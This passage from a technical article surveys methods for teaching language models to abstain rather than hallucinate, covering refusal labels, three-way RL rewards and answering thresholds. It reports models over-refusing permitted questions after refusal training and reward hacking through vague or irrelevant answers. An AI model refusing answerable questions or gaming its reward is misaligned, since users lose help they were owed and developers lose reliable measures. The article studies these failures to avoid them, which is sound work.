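
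After 50 passes over Unknown facts, the model got barely half of the HighlyKnown test questions right. It got only 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, so learning one set of Unknown facts barely helped with others. MaybeKnown questions were the best training data, raising accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown questions. As in the celebrity experiment, the easy gains came from facts the model half knew.

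Gekhman and colleagues call these losses hallucinations, but this is a narrower measure than the hallucination rate. It counts only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning and gets wrong afterwards, which correspond to the "broken" answers in the decomposition above.

### What later work confirmed and revised

The 2024 experiments used a single model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the open models Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and found the same pattern. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested on other HighlyKnown questions. For the smallest model, accuracy on those test questions peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts.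 Accuracy stayed stable when they left the Unknown facts out.

The model learned about 7,600 of the 8,000 new facts. If it lost 15% of all the comparable facts it already knew, and it knew more than about 50,000 of them, it would have lost more facts than it learned.

The good news is that Kaplan and colleagues could avoid most of the loss. In one approach they trained only part of the model. A language model alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, and earlier research suggests that the feed-forward layers hold most of the facts. In the other approach, called self-distillation, they trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy of it, and then added the new facts while penalising any drift away from the copy's predictions:

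$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second, weighted by $\lambda$ (they used 1), measures how far the model's next-token probabilities differ from the frozen copy's.

| Fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5-1.5B | New facts right (%) | Held-out old facts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
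| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | at least 93 | 91 |
| All parameters, known facts only | none in training | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the question format but almost no new facts, which is useful when a developer wants to change only the model's behaviour. Self-distillation taught the model nearly all the new facts and lowered accuracy by about 2 points from its peak. Both methods also reduced the drop in accuracy when the model was trained on Alpaca, an instruction-following dataset that contains facts only incidentally. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 7.4 points from the peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training.

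The explanation has changed more than the finding. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns to give answers its knowledge doesn't support. Another possible explanation was that the model runs out of capacity to store facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested both by teaching models invented facts about two kinds of names. Some names looked real, such as "Bergadena" for a city, and others were random strings, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts about realistic names, but even a million facts about random strings caused almost none.

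A model that lacked capacity should have forgotten old facts in both cases. It should also have formed a habit of unsupported answering in both, since every example required an answer it didn't know. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have overlapping internal representations. I am less ready to rule out the habit, because a model could learn to guess about random strings while still answering as before about ordinary names. But interference explains why keeping the model close to its earlier predictions protects old facts.

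Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also revise the earlier account in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented people with four attributes (birth year, death year, major and university) and taught a Qwen model about some of them through further pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model using only unknown people for one attribute and only known people for the other three. Accuracy on the first attribute fell by more than half, even though the test covered only known people.

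They also varied the share of one attribute's examples that were new. With the same number of new facts, the model did much worse when they removed the known examples of that attribute than when they kept them. Even a small amount of new data did serious harm when every example of its attribute was new, so the overall share of new facts isn't enough to judge the risk. Adding a few known examples near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

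Dang and colleagues found that models with more of these errors paid less attention to the name in the question. This seems to conflict with the findings of Zucchet and colleagues, who saw very stable attention patterns during fine-tuning and reproduced the collapse in a small network without attention. The attention-only results above also point to the feed-forward layers. Perhaps changes in those layers cause the weaker attention by altering the signals that later attention layers receive.

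The remedies are clearer than the mechanism. If a run doesn't need new facts, the safest option is to remove questions the starting model never gets right from the answer data, or relabel them as refusals. When Gekhman and colleagues filtered out the Unknown examples, accuracy at the best stopping point hardly changed, and longer training did little harm. If the run does need new facts, the data should include known examples of every question type. The developer should also track accuracy on a held-out set of questions that the starting model always got right, because a fall means that training on the new facts is damaging the model's knowledge of old ones.

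### Map the knowledge boundary by repeated sampling

All these remedies require a list of what the model knows. To make one:

1. Take the prompt that demands a best guess and prepare several versions of it.
2. Sample the starting model several times on each question, spreading the samples over the versions.
3. Grade every answer against the reference.
4. Sort the questions into always right, sometimes right and never right, and keep the raw counts.

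The sorting depends heavily on the number of samples. If the model answers a question correctly with fixed probability $p$ and the samples are independent, then after $n$ samples the question falls in "never" with probability $(1-p)^n$ and in "always" with probability $p^n$.

| True chance of a right answer | Label | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never right | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
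| 20% | Never right | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 1% |
| 90% | Always right | 66% | 43% | 19% | under 1% |
| 99% | Always right | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Taking more samples moves questions from both extremes into "sometimes", even though the model hasn't changed, so two maps are comparable only if they use the same number of samples. Even if none of $n$ samples is right, the true success rate could be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, which is 53% for four samples, 31% for eight and 17% for 16.

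Samples from one prompt aren't fully independent, because the prompt affects the answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that changing the worked examples in the prompt affected the answers, even when the examples were about the same kind of question. When they used fewer than ten prompts, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the test questions labelled Unknown, which suggests that they had mislabelled some of them by using too few prompts.

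Taking more samples also produces more lucky guesses. A guess with a 2% chance of being right will succeed at least once in 160 samples about 96% of the time. Under the 2024 sorting, only 5% of the questions about which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those about where a person was born. The model may well know more about countries, but countries are also easier to guess. The WeaklyKnown category probably contains many lucky guesses, since the fine-tuned models in the table above got at most about 12% of its test questions right at the best stopping point.

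A minimum success rate is therefore a better test for "sometimes" than a single right answer. To set that rate, a developer can check how often the model gives the same answer to other questions of the same type. If the model answers "France" to 10% of all questions about where a place is, then one "France" in ten attempts is no sign that it knows where a particular French village is.

Grading errors also distort estimates of what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer. They checked 100 answers that failed to match and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases and four were more or less specific than the reference. A model that consistently words a fact differently from the reference would seem not to know it.

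The map also shows whether a training set can teach abstention. Gao and colleagues sampled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times on each training question and built an easy set, which it got right about 90% of the time, and a hard set, which it got right about 10% of the time. After training with their KARL method on the easy set, which had very few questions for it to decline, the model withheld only 0.5% of its answers on NaturalQuestions and got 51.0% of the questions wrong. After training on the hard set, it withheld 38.6% and got 18.4% wrong.

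### Teach refusal with labelled examples

Once the questions are sorted, the simplest way to teach refusal is to change the target answers, as Yang and colleagues did with their fixed apology. R-Tuning, a widely used method from 2023, is similar. According to Gao and colleagues, it changes the answer to "I don't know" for every question on which the model's samples show uncertainty.

Kang and colleagues (2024) partly explain why this should carry over to new questions. They examined how fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions and found, in Gekhman and colleagues' summary, that the responses mimic those paired with unknown examples in the fine-tuning data. So a model should guess at unfamiliar questions if the data gives a specific answer to every question, and decline to answer them if the data pairs unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The developer can choose how the model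 responds by default to a question it can't answer, without teaching it any facts.

Gekhman and colleagues tried this by changing every Unknown answer in their half-known, half-Unknown training set to "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. With the original labels, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Risk fell from 57.0% to 38.2%, but accuracy over all questions also fell, from 43.0% to about 36.3% ($0.587 \times 0.618$).

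The model withheld 41.3% of its answers and lost 6.7 points of accuracy. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly 16% of the withheld answers would have been right and 84% wrong. If it had withheld answers at random, 57% of them would have been wrong, so the model had learned something about what it knew.

The new labels also prevented most of the damage from long training. After 50 passes, the model with "I don't know" labels still got 61.8% of the answers it gave right, though it answered slightly fewer questions (55.6%). With the original labels, accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. This makes sense because the relabelled set contains no new facts to interfere with the old ones. Refusal labels are easier to learn than factual ones, and they also seem to do less harm to what the model already knows.

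### Labels go stale and refusals spread

R-Tuning may make a model refuse questions it should answer. Gao and colleagues reran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using NaturalQuestions as training data, and also tested the model on TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). The "before" columns are for the same model with only a prompt that lets it abstain.

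| Test set | Withheld, before (%) | Withheld, after (%) | Risk, before (%) | Risk, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 6.0 | 56.8 | 58.8 | 42.6 |
| TriviaQA | 1.3 | 35.9 | 27.5 | 13.6 |
| BioASQ | 0.3 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 18.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.3 | 87.8 | 18.1 | 15.6 |

On TriviaQA and BioASQ, the risk at least halved, so the model had some ability to select which answers to withhold. On ARC-Challenge, it withheld 87.8% of its answers, although the prompted model had been wrong on only 18.0% of the questions. Even if it withheld every wrong answer, at least 69.5% of all the questions were ones it had previously answered correctly and now declined. The few answers it still gave were hardly more reliable than before, so its refusals on this test were close to random.

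The hallucination rate fell from 18.0% to 1.9%, but accuracy also fell, from 81.7% to 10.3%, which the hallucination rate alone does not show.

The change of format may have caused the problem, since the model learned to refuse by training on open-ended questions and ARC-Challenge is multiple choice. But the same training did less harm to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which withheld 45.0% of its ARC-Challenge answers while its risk fell from 11.2% to 4.4%. R-Tuning was also a baseline in a paper that proposes a rival method, so more careful tuning might give better results. Still, testing either model only on the kind of question it was trained on would miss the problem.

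Labels also go out of date as the model changes. R-Tuning records what the model knows before training and then treats that record as fixed. Suppose a developer labels each question by whether the starting model answers it correctly, then trains the model to answer better. The GRPO run that rewarded only right answers gained 17.6 percentage points of accuracy on NaturalQuestions. After a gain of that size, at least 17.6% of the questions would have an outdated "I don't know" label, whether or not the model had learned any new facts. Further training on those labels would teach the model to withhold answers it had just learned to give.

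"Known" labels can also become wrong. If fine-tuning adds new facts and impairs recall of old ones, the model will lose the answers to some questions labeled "known", and training will then push it to answer them anyway. The labels don't transfer between models either, because a question that one model never gets right may be easy for another.

The straightforward remedy is to sample the model again and redo the labels after each round of training, including any supervised refusal training that precedes reinforcement learning. KARL updates the labels at every step, counting a question as answerable if at least one response in the current group is right. This keeps the labels current, but each label depends on very few samples. With groups of four, the model withheld 56.8% of its NaturalQuestions answers and got 32.2% right. With groups of eight, it withheld 40.6% and got 42.7% right, and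 doubling the group size to 16 brought no further gain. If the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, the question will look unanswerable in 41% of groups of four, compared with 17% of groups of eight. Training with small groups will therefore often reward the model for withholding an answer that it could sometimes give.

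## Set the reward for right, wrong and withheld answers

The labels used in supervised fine-tuning determine which questions a model learns to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines how likely an answer has to be right before it earns more reward on average than "I don't know".

### Ordinary grading favours guessing

When wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, even a blind guess at a birthday scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 1–10 scale and may still score an abstention below a fair response that contains a hallucination. A model that admits uncertainty therefore loses points on most of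 the tests that developers compete on, and adding one more hallucination test doesn't change that.

The same incentive operates during training. In *EchoSpec* (2026), a study of models that search for evidence before answering, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on answerable questions with a reward only for matching the reference answer. In three runs, the model's abstention rate on questions whose evidence they had deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps.

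Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is 1 for $t = 0.5$, 3 for $t = 0.75$ (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for $t = 0.9$. Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. If the prompt states the threshold, one model can be the best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. If the penalty is hidden, a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be.

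The main objection is that there is no correct penalty. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date, and the same question can matter more to one user than to another. The paper concedes this but argues that even an arbitrary threshold makes grading objective if everyone knows it in advance. Announcing the threshold makes the grading fair, but it doesn't help a model that can't tell whether it is 75% sure, and the paper leaves open whether existing models can adapt to a stated threshold. Three grades may also be too few, because "sometime in autumn" would be a true and fairly useful answer to the question about Kalai's birthday but is neither the date nor an abstention.

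### Calculate the answering threshold

A developer who sets a training reward faces the same choice of penalty. Let $c$, $a$ and $w$ be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer would be right. Answering earns $pc + (1-p)w$ on average and abstaining earns $a$. If $c$ is greater than $w$, answering is better when

$$p > \frac{a-w}{c-w}$$

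The right-hand side is the answering threshold.

| Right, $c$ | Withheld, $a$ | Wrong, $w$ | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −4.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the binary reward. In the last row, abstaining earns the same reward as a right answer, so answering is never better than abstaining, and is only as good when the answer is certain to be right.

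The threshold depends only on the relative spacing of the three rewards. Adding the same number to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves it unchanged, so rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer give the same threshold as 1, 0 and −1. One way to choose a threshold is to compare a mix of right and wrong answers with the same number of abstentions. At a threshold of 0.75, three right answers and one wrong one earn the same total reward as four abstentions. A developer who would rather have the four abstentions needs a higher threshold.

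C. K. Chow analysed this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

Chow's rule describes an ideal chooser that knows $p$ for each question and always takes the better option. A model in training does neither, and what it learns on one question affects how it handles others, so its behavior can differ greatly from what the rule implies. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent, which looks things up in several steps before answering. It earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for an abstention. An ideal chooser would abstain only when its chance of being right was below 5%. The agent ended up abstaining on 99.9% of questions, although the same model answered 49% correctly when abstentions earned nothing.

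Refusals can also increase when the reward discourages them. In one experiment, *KnowRL* (2025) changed the reward for refusing from positive to −1 and left the other rewards alone, and the refusal rate still rose at first. The researchers attribute the early rise to the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the model cautious early in training.

### What a three-way reward changed

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of a three-way reward in *TruthRL*, the method that Gao and colleagues used as a baseline for KARL. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They took the training questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with accompanying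 web pages. They tested the models with and without retrieved documents on CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the last two of which have questions that require combining several facts. The prompt always allowed "I don't know", and a larger model graded the answers.

These are the results for Llama on CRAG, with the withheld share calculated by subtraction:

| Setting | Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Withheld (%) |
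|---|---|---|---|---|
| With documents | None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| With documents | Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| With documents | Three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Without documents | None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Without documents | Binary reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Without documents | Three-way reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

The paper's main result is a fall in the hallucination rate from 43.5% to 19.4%. About a third of that drop came from more right answers and the rest from abstentions. Without documents, the rate fell further, by 28.2 points, but the share of right answers also fell slightly, so the entire improvement came from abstaining. A model can get better at finding answers in documents, but without them it has only its parametric knowledge.

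The other benchmarks show a similar pattern. Averaged over all four without documents, Llama's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 31.0% with the three-way reward, and Qwen's fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. With the binary reward, they rose to 36.7% and 28.6%. So the three-way reward led the model to withhold some right answers, but most of the answers it withheld would probably have been wrong. On CRAG without documents, Llama answered 45 percentage points more of the questions with the binary reward than with the three-way reward, and on balance only about 9% of those extra answers were right.

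The balance between more right answers and more abstentions also varies with the kind of question. On CRAG comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, Llama's wrong answers fell by 23.3 points with documents. Right answers rose by 19.4 points and abstentions by only 3.9.

The three-way reward can make abstentions more or less likely, depending on the other answers in the GRPO group. An abstention scores 0, which is above the group's average whenever the group has more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a group of eight has one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The average is −0.5, and the advantages are about +2.1 for the right answer, +0.7 for each abstention and −0.7 for each wrong answer, so the update favours both answering correctly and abstaining. If five answers were right and one wrong, the abstentions would fall below the average and become less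 likely. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the effective size of the penalty but not its direction. With the binary reward, abstentions and wrong answers always get the same advantage.

Wei, Yang and colleagues found that abstentions quickly fell to nearly zero during training with the binary reward. With the three-way reward, the model kept abstaining. The share of abstentions rose steadily in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, but fell in groups with at least one right answer. They describe all groups with a right answer as discouraging abstention, although the group with one right answer in eight is an exception.

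This is good evidence that the model learned which questions to abstain on as well as how often to abstain. But a question moves from one group to the other as soon as the model samples a right answer to it, which could account for some of the divergence. A test on hard CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly, avoids this problem. When given documents, the three-way model abstained on 84.5% of these questions and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the binary model got nearly all the questions wrong.

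### Test several values for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They report hallucination and abstention rates on CRAG with documents. The accuracy and thresholds below follow from these figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
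| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The model abstained more as the threshold rose, as it should. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 increased abstentions by 8.6 points and reduced right answers by only 1.1 points, which is worthwhile for most purposes. Raising it again to 0.75 increased abstentions by another 9.7 points and reduced right answers by 6.1 points, so only about 37% of the newly withheld answers would have been wrong. That share would be similar for a model that chose ideally when to abstain, because the answers it newly withheld at this step would be those with a 50–75% chance of being right.

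The paper concludes that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but it scores models by accuracy minus hallucination rate, which equals the average reward when abstentions earn 0. If each abstention counts for half a point instead, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining scores 51.6 and the model trained with 0 scores 49.2. The experiment shows that developers can use the reward to control how often a model abstains, but they still have to choose the rate they want.

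The reward also doesn't determine the abstention rate by itself. Wei, Yang and colleagues trained a Llama model on CRAG, and it withheld 25.3% of its answers on NaturalQuestions without documents. Gao and colleagues used the same three rewards on the same starting model but trained it on NaturalQuestions, and it withheld 53.6%. The two papers may differ in other ways too, such as the prompt, but models trained with a threshold of 0.50 can have very different abstention rates.

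A higher reward for abstaining on questions outside the model's knowledge boundary did not help. Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled the starting model 256 times on each training question and, if no answer was right, gave +1 for abstaining on that question and −1 for anything else. When the model was given documents, this raised the hallucination rate on CRAG from 19.4% to 21.9% and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The researchers suspect that the labels went out of date as the model improved, a problem that also affects fixed refusal labels in fine-tuning.

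A poor grader can also raise the threshold without the developer noticing. If it marks only a fraction $g$ of right answers as right, an answer with a chance $p$ of being right has only a chance $gp$ of earning the reward. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, answering then has a higher expected reward than withholding only if $p > 0.5/g$. The threshold is 83% if the grader accepts 60% of right answers, and if it accepts half or fewer, no answer is worth giving. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced their grading model with simple rules, the trained model withheld about 96% of its answers and got practically none right. It's worth checking a sample of the grader's rejections by hand before training with any penalty for wrong answers.

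### Vary the reward with the question

A fixed reward treats an abstention on a question that the model nearly always gets right the same as one on a question that it never does. Zhang, Fan and colleagues make the reward depend on the model's earlier success with each question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reward for abstaining is built in steps:

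1. Take a version of the model trained without abstention and estimate its success rate $p_i$ on each training question.
2. Raise any rate below 0.05 to 0.05, so that the model keeps some incentive to try hard questions.
3. Set the basic reward for abstaining to $1 - p_i^{\gamma}$. The exponent $\gamma$, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1.
4. During training, compare how often the model abstains with how often these rates would predict. If it abstains too much, lower the reward for abstaining, and if it abstains too little, raise it.

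With $\gamma = 1$, abstaining earns 0.2 on a question the model usually gets right ($p_i = 0.8$) and 0.8 on one it usually gets wrong ($p_i = 0.2$). Lower values of $\gamma$ shrink these rewards to discourage refusing, which takes less effort than searching. The researchers found that models tend to refuse too readily. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the two rewards are about 0.04 and 0.28.

The formula also implies a single answering threshold. If the model's current chance of success is still $p$, answering is better when $p > 1 - p^{\gamma}$. The threshold is 0.50 with $\gamma = 1$, about 0.38 with $\gamma = 0.5$ and about 0.25 with $\gamma = 0.2$. So the reward varies between questions, but the line between answering and abstaining stays in one place. What the variation adds is a stronger push away from that line on both sides, which could help a model that is bad at judging its own chances. (Training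 also rewarded good citations, with a larger weight than the answer itself, so these thresholds describe only part of the incentive.)

The researchers trained the model both from scratch and after a "cold start", in which it learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The results below are averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

| Start | Reward for abstaining | Right (%) | Withheld (%) | Risk (%) |
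|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3 | 1.7 | 50.0 |
| From scratch | 0.05 | 0.0 | 99.9 | – |
| From scratch | By question, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 45.9 | 24.6 | 40.9 |
| Cold start | 0 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 44.1 |
| Cold start | 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 35.1 |
| Cold start | By question, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 50.9 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| Cold start | By question, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9 | 19.2 | 33.8 |

The per-question reward made the biggest difference when training started from scratch, where even a tiny fixed reward led the model to refuse every question. After a cold start, fixed rewards worked reasonably well. At nearly the same coverage, a fixed reward of 0.2 gave a risk of 35.1%, and the per-question reward with $\gamma = 0.25$ gave 33.6%, only 1.5 points lower. The two methods are harder to tell apart at higher abstention rates. The per-question reward also requires an extra pass over the training questions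 to estimate success rates, so a developer whose model already answers well might try a fixed reward first.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates success from the current GRPO group, which avoids both the extra pass and stale estimates. It uses TruthRL's rewards and adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempted answers that are right. This term is positive when most attempts are wrong and negative when most are right, so it strengthens the push towards abstaining or answering but again leaves the threshold at 0.50.

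They add the adjustment after GRPO has calculated the advantages. Changing the reward itself would raise the group's average on hard questions, which would weaken the signal from rare right answers. In their test, changing the reward lowered accuracy by 0.76 points compared with TruthRL. The final method beat TruthRL at deciding when to abstain on 17 of 31 test sets, with almost identical accuracy. That is barely more than half, and each result comes from a single training run, so the benefit of the adjustment is unproven.

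### In long answers, omission does the work of abstaining

A long answer, such as a biography or an explanation, contains many claims, and a model can avoid errors by leaving out the doubtful ones. Researchers usually measure hallucination in long answers as the share of claims that are wrong, so the rates below are per claim rather than per question unless stated otherwise.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use an all-or-nothing reward. They save up to ten relevant web pages for each training prompt. During training, the system retrieves the most relevant passages from these pages, and a separate checker model compares them with the whole response. The response earns 0 if the checker finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Checking the whole response at once is two to four times faster than extracting and checking each claim.

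Under this reward, longer answers are riskier. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, a response with ten claims has a 60% chance of having no errors, and one with 30 claims has a 21% chance. Adding a claim can never raise the expected reward. A short "I don't know" earns 1, the same as a right answer (the last row of the threshold table), so a model that perfectly maximized this reward alone would say almost nothing.

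The model keeps answering because the training objective also penalises it for moving away from the starting model's behaviour. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this KL penalty. In theory, the best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Right answers and abstentions have the same reward, so their ratio stays the same and only wrong answers become rarer. If the starting model answered a question correctly 20% of the time, answered wrongly 70% and abstained 10%, the trained model would answer correctly about two-thirds of the time and abstain otherwise. To do this on new questions, though, the model would have to know which of its possible answers was right.

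The model mostly learned to withhold. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on two sets of short questions, PopQA and GPQA, once allowing it to abstain and once requiring a best guess. When it could abstain on PopQA, its share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and its share of right answers fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. It withheld 55.2% of its answers after training. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. The pattern was the same on GPQA, where wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and best-guess accuracy barely changed, from 48.2% to 48.8%. The abstract describes these results as 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers, but those figures are percentage points, and the relative falls are 62% and 43%.

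Something similar happened in long answers. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had learned to leave out claims, most of them wrong, so the share of wrong claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8%.

The model could still hack the reward, meaning it could earn a high score in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In one comparison with $\beta = 0.001$, the model produced very short, uninformative responses, and tripling $\beta$ prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run also used the lower value, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 54.7 to 53.9, so the safe value seems to vary between settings. The researchers also stopped training if any general benchmark score fell by more than 10%, a sensible precaution because the reward never favors detail.

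When Chen, Asai and colleagues used the share of correct claims as a baseline reward, the model learned to add correct but irrelevant facts and to make general statements that were trivially true. Its AlpacaEval score fell to 42.2.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, try to prevent this by rewarding precision, detail and relevance together. If a response contains $n$ claims that can be checked and web searches support $s$ of them, the reward is

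$$\frac{s}{n+1} + \lambda \log(1+s) + \mu\, I$$

The first term is roughly precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. In the third, $I$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the response over the starting model's and 0 otherwise. Responses in the wrong format get −1.

Adding a claim raises the precision term, on average, if the claim's chance $p$ of being right is greater than the term's current value, $s/(n+1)$. With seven supported claims out of ten, the next claim needs a chance of more than about 64%. This threshold rises as the answer gets more accurate, so the reward pushes an already careful model to be more careful. The 1 in the denominator also discourages very short answers, since one correct claim scores 0.50 while ten correct claims out of ten score 0.91.

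The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on examples of factual reasoning and then with GRPO. They compared several weightings on six benchmarks. The win rate is how often a separate judge preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
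| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The second training run in the table has the best precision and the worst win rate. Its responses contained many true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term largely fixed this problem, but a large weight on detail brought it back. The model in the paper's headline results was trained with only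 the precision and relevance terms, with the weight on detail set to zero.

That model made more supported claims per response than the original, 29.0 compared with 23.5, and half as many unsupported ones. In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward reduced incorrect information but did not increase correct information. The comparison is only suggestive because the two papers used different models and tests, and humans did not check the claims in either the training or the evaluation of the headline model. Still, it shows why a developer training on long answers should log supported claims, unsupported claims and a measure of relevance separately, because precision can rise when the model makes more true claims, makes fewer false ones, or changes the subject.

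## Read the curve: wrong answers can fall before right answers rise

Wang and colleagues' MiMo run shows how a model changes step by step under a three-way reward. They used GRPO to train two models that reason at length before responding, MiMo-7B and Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-4B. A right answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, with −0.2 for a response in the wrong format. To maximize its expected reward, a model would answer whenever its chance of being right was above 10%. Training lasted 140 steps with a batch size of 256.

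Besides the partly unanswerable mathematics problems, the training data included questions that call for long answers. Some came with a passage from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and the model had to answer from the passage. Others began as short TriviaQA questions, which a language model rewrote as open-ended ones. In the example Wang and colleagues gave the rewriting model, a question about who won the 2008 Wimbledon final becomes a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname.

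On TriviaQA, MiMo's hallucination rate fell steeply before step 40, while its accuracy barely rose. Accuracy rose substantially only after the hallucination rate levelled off. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model first learns to stop giving wrong information and then learns to produce right answers, which is slower and harder.

The first half of this reading follows from arithmetic, because the withheld share has to grow if wrong answers fall steeply and right answers hardly rise.

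The second half is less secure. Once the hallucination rate is flat, any further gain in accuracy requires an equal drop in the share of questions withheld. Suppose that at step 40 MiMo got 38% of questions right and 27% wrong, and withheld the other 35%. If it ended with 43% right and still 27% wrong, the withheld share would have fallen to 30%. On balance, the model would have replaced refusals with right answers. It may have learned those answers after step 40, or it may already have been able to produce them but withheld them. To find out, a developer could make the model answer every question and compare its accuracy at steps 40 and 140.

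The two changes overlapped, since accuracy rose a little in the early steps. One way to define their order is to compare when each rate completed half of its total change. By that rule, MiMo reduced its errors first.

### Most of the fall in errors came from withholding

Wang and colleagues trained one version of MiMo with a reward for reasoning quality and one without. The second is the simpler test of the three-way reward.

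| Share of all questions (%) | Before | After, reasoning not rewarded | After, reasoning rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: right | 36.5 | 43.3 | 45.9 |
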